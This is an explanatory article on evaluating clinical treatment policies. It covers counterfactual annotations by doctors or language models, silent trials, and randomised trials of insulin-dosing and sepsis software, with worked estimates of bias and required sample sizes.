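A SMART does not measure the value of current practice, because random assignment replaces the doctors' choices. To show that a policy is better than usual care, researchers need to either add a usual-care group or assume that the trial's participants resemble the hospital's other patients. If doctors override some assignments, the trial still compares the assignments fairly, but not the treatments that patients actually received.

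Randomisation cannot fill every gap in the data, because doctors can ethically randomise only between treatments they consider reasonable for the patient. If they never give a treatment because they believe it is dangerous, an ethics committee is unlikely to approve assigning it at random, so the treatment will remain without data.

### Logging what a protocol recommended

A computerised protocol can store its version, the measurements it used and the dose it recommended, alongside the dose the patient got. For example, in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested software that read the records of patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals and calculated their insulin doses for the next 24 hours. Doctors confirmed or changed the doses on their morning rounds, and the researchers recorded every departure from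 the advice.

Doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. With about ten recommendations per patient, roughly 90% of patients would have received every recommended dose if departures were spread evenly. The behaviour policy can therefore be recovered almost completely from the log. But eight departures are far too few to show whether different doses would have been better. Strict protocols cause the same problem in ordinary records.

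The log can also include the doctor's reason for departing from the protocol, which would record some otherwise hidden information. But software that asks for a reason only at departures would miss the same information about other patients. Suppose the protocol advises against a drug, and doctors give it mainly to patients who look worse. The log would record "looked worse" for many treated patients, but not which untreated patients also looked worse. A fair comparison needs that information for both groups, so the software should ask for a reason at every decision, or at a random sample of decisions. This takes up doctors' time, and some will click whichever answer is quickest.

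Zhao recommends recording how the software presented its advice and how long doctors took to respond, because both can affect what doctors do. If a protocol permits two treatments, the software could also pick one at random and record the probability of that choice, provided that patients consent and the doctor can override it. Routine care would then provide known treatment probabilities.

### Asking doctors about the treatment they did not give

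Asking a panel of doctors what they would have done in past cases is a poor way to estimate treatment probabilities. If 100 doctors answer about one case and half choose the drug, the margin of error is 10 percentage points. The diuretic hospital can estimate the rate in each state to within about 1 point by counting treatments in its records. The panel also sees only the chart, and its members may give the textbook answer instead of what they would do on a night shift.

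It is more useful to ask what would have happened under another treatment. The answers are called counterfactual annotations. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, showed that adding them to the data as extra patients can distort the estimate of a policy's value. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient, one with an outcome of 1 and the other with an outcome of 0, whatever the treatment. Every policy then has a value of 0.5. If the data contain one patient of each kind, and a correct annotation for the first is added as a third record, two-thirds of the records describe the first kind and the estimate rises to 0.67.

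Their solution is to divide each patient's weight between the actual outcome and the annotations. If annotators judge every alternative and all treatments get equal weight, the estimate for a single decision is the average over patients of

π(a | s) R + Σ π(a′ | s) g(a′)

where a is the treatment given, R the actual outcome, and g(a′) the predicted outcome of each other treatment a′. The doctors' policy does not appear in this formula. With only some alternatives annotated, the weights depend on π_b again.

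Complete annotations can correct for hidden information if the annotator has it. In the bedside example, ordinary reweighting estimates 82% survival without the drug, but the true rate is 70%. If the treating doctors correctly predict how each treated patient would have fared without the drug, taking into account how the patient looked, the formula gives 70%. An annotator who sees only the chart would probably predict 82% for these patients, because 82% of untreated patients with the same chart survived, and the estimate would again be 82%.

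Tang and Wiens tested the method in a sepsis simulator, with 50 datasets of 1,000 simulated patients each. They measured error as the root mean squared error of the estimated policy values.

| Annotations | Error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 77 |
| Ideal, added as extra records | 0.128 | 207 |
| Ideal, with the new weights | 0.013 | 994 |
| Assuming current practice continues afterwards | 0.070 | 994 |
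| The same, after correction | 0.028 | 994 |

Ideal annotations reduced the error by almost 90%. But they require the annotator to imagine that, after the alternative treatment, the new policy makes every later decision. Doctors are more likely to imagine that care would continue as usual, and this bias made the error about five times larger. Tang and Wiens reduced the bias by estimating the difference between the two policies from the recorded data, which makes the result depend partly on a learned model again. The effective sample size was 994 in all three cases, so it did not reveal the bias.

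Complete annotation also takes a lot of work. The diuretic hospital would need one prediction for each of its 238,120 decisions, which would take about 4,000 hours at one minute per prediction. The AI Clinician's training data, with 24 alternatives per decision, would need about 4.6 million predictions.

### What to do when the annotators are wrong

In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to put imperfect annotations into a doubly robust estimator. In their simulations, consistent bias in the annotations did much more harm than random noise. The best method used annotations only in the outcome model and computed the weighted correction from real outcomes alone. They proved that this estimator stays unbiased even if the annotations are biased.

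However, the proof requires the true treatment probabilities. Suppose 90% of patients survive with a drug that doctors give half of the time, but the outcome model, misled by annotators, predicts 60%. The correction raises the estimate to 90% with the correct probability of 0.5, but to 97.5% with an estimated probability of 0.4. A hospital can therefore avoid relying on π_b if it trusts its annotators completely, or tolerate biased annotators if it knows π_b, but this estimator can still be wrong when the annotators are biased and π_b is unknown.

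More annotations can also make the estimate worse. In *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) derived rules for when another annotation is worth having, again assuming known probabilities. Suppose doctors choose a treatment 20% of the time, the hospital has 50 records of it with 85% survival, and annotations are as noisy as real outcomes. If annotators are consistently 10 points too optimistic, the best number of annotations is about six, according to the formula for a single treatment. Those six reduce the relevant part of the variance by only 5%, and with more than 12 the estimate is worse than with none. If the bias is below about 3 points, every additional annotation helps. In a synthetic clinical problem, choosing annotations with these considerations in mind reduced the mean squared error by about 21% compared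 with using no annotations.

Language models are a cheaper source of annotations. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict patients' potassium or sodium levels after a different dose, then converted the predictions into rewards. When the records came from patients on low doses and the target policy from patients on high doses, the annotations reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the two policies were nearly identical, there was little error to remove. The gains levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium.

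These tasks are unusually easy to annotate because the outcome is one laboratory value a few hours later. Predicting whether a patient with sepsis will survive for 90 days is much harder. The reference value also came from the outcomes of the high-dose patients, who may differ from the low-dose patients in other ways, so the measured error reflects more than the difference in policy. Newer models may predict better, but they also lack any information that the chart omits.

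In all four studies, the annotations came from simulations or language models, so the studies don't show how biased doctors' annotations would be. A hospital could get some idea of this bias by asking doctors to predict the outcomes of treatments that patients did receive, without showing them the results. But doctors may be less accurate about treatments they rarely give, and annotations matter most for those treatments.

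### Silent trials

A silent trial, in which doctors never see the software's recommendations, shows whether the software can handle late or missing measurements and how often its recommendations differ from what doctors do now.

A silent trial poses little direct risk to patients, because their care does not change. For the same reason, it provides no outcomes under the new policy. Researchers still have to estimate the policy's value by reweighting or with an outcome model, and unrecorded information can still bias the result. But a silent trial would be a good time to collect annotations, because the doctor is with the patient and can take into account what the chart omits. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden advice suggests that a patient is in danger.

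Small observational studies serve a similar purpose. *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* describes an Imperial College London study of a reinforcement learning tool for sepsis at two sites, with an estimated 15 participants. That number may be enough to find faults in the software, but not to measure a change in survival.

### Testing learned policies on patients

Many recent results come from retrospective comparisons. In October 2026, researchers in South Korea and the United States published VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings learned from patient records and intensive care doctors' preferences. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), patients whose care was closer to its advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a group of 283 and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011 at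 another hospital. The comparison was weighted, but nobody assigned patients to follow the advice, so the patients whose care was closer to it may have been easier to treat.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial of a learned insulin policy in 16 patients. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, without severe hypoglycaemia. The trial had no control group, and glucose might have fallen under ordinary hospital care too.

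A trial of text messages for depression and anxiety shows how misleading a comparison without controls can be. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, one group received messages chosen by a learning algorithm, another received random messages, and a third only had its mood monitored. Depression scores fell by an average of 25% across all groups, and the algorithm was not better overall. It did better among people with mild depression, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. The algorithm learned during the trial instead of from medical records, which is possible because a badly chosen text message does little harm. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) likewise used a large randomised trial to test a learning system for physical activity.

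The insulin trial by Ying and colleagues is the strongest of these tests of software that treats patients, although they describe the software as machine learning, not specifically as reinforcement learning. They randomised 149 hospital patients to doses based on the software's advice or doses chosen by senior specialists. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the specialists, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0).

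The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 6 points, or almost an hour and a half a day. The result therefore meets a criterion of the same form as safe policy improvement, with ζ at 6 points and δ at 0.025, and nobody had to estimate the specialists' treatment probabilities. It does not show that the software is better than the specialists, but each of them had more than ten years' experience, so matching them is harder than matching average care. Doctors reviewed every dose, so the trial tested the software together with their supervision.

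A review of randomised trials, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, includes this one alongside trials of systems that control insulin pumps automatically. It notes that "AI-assisted" covers many kinds of technology, so success with one is little evidence that another works.

The evidence for sepsis has not reached this stage. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a review from November 2026, still calls for randomised comparisons of any AI treatment recommendation.

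### How many patients a trial needs

Ying and colleagues needed only 149 patients because they measured glucose continuously, whereas survival gives one yes-or-no result per patient. A trial needs about 1,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in survival from 85% to 90%. Ruling out a loss of more than one percentage point takes about 40,000 patients if the two policies are equally good. That is a large trial, but even the tighter form of the theorem for estimated baselines needed 7.5 million admissions to limit the added loss alone to one point.

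Policies that usually defer to the doctor can be tested on fewer patients. Confirming the learned diuretic policy's estimated reduction in mortality, from 6.2% to 5.7%, would take about 70,000 patients. But nearly all of the estimated benefit came from patients who reached one of the two states where the policy contradicted most doctors. A trial that randomises patients when they first reach one of those states would need about 3,600, if the estimate is right. Doctors had given diuretics to about a third of such patients, so randomising them would also be easier to justify than in states where nearly all doctors agree.
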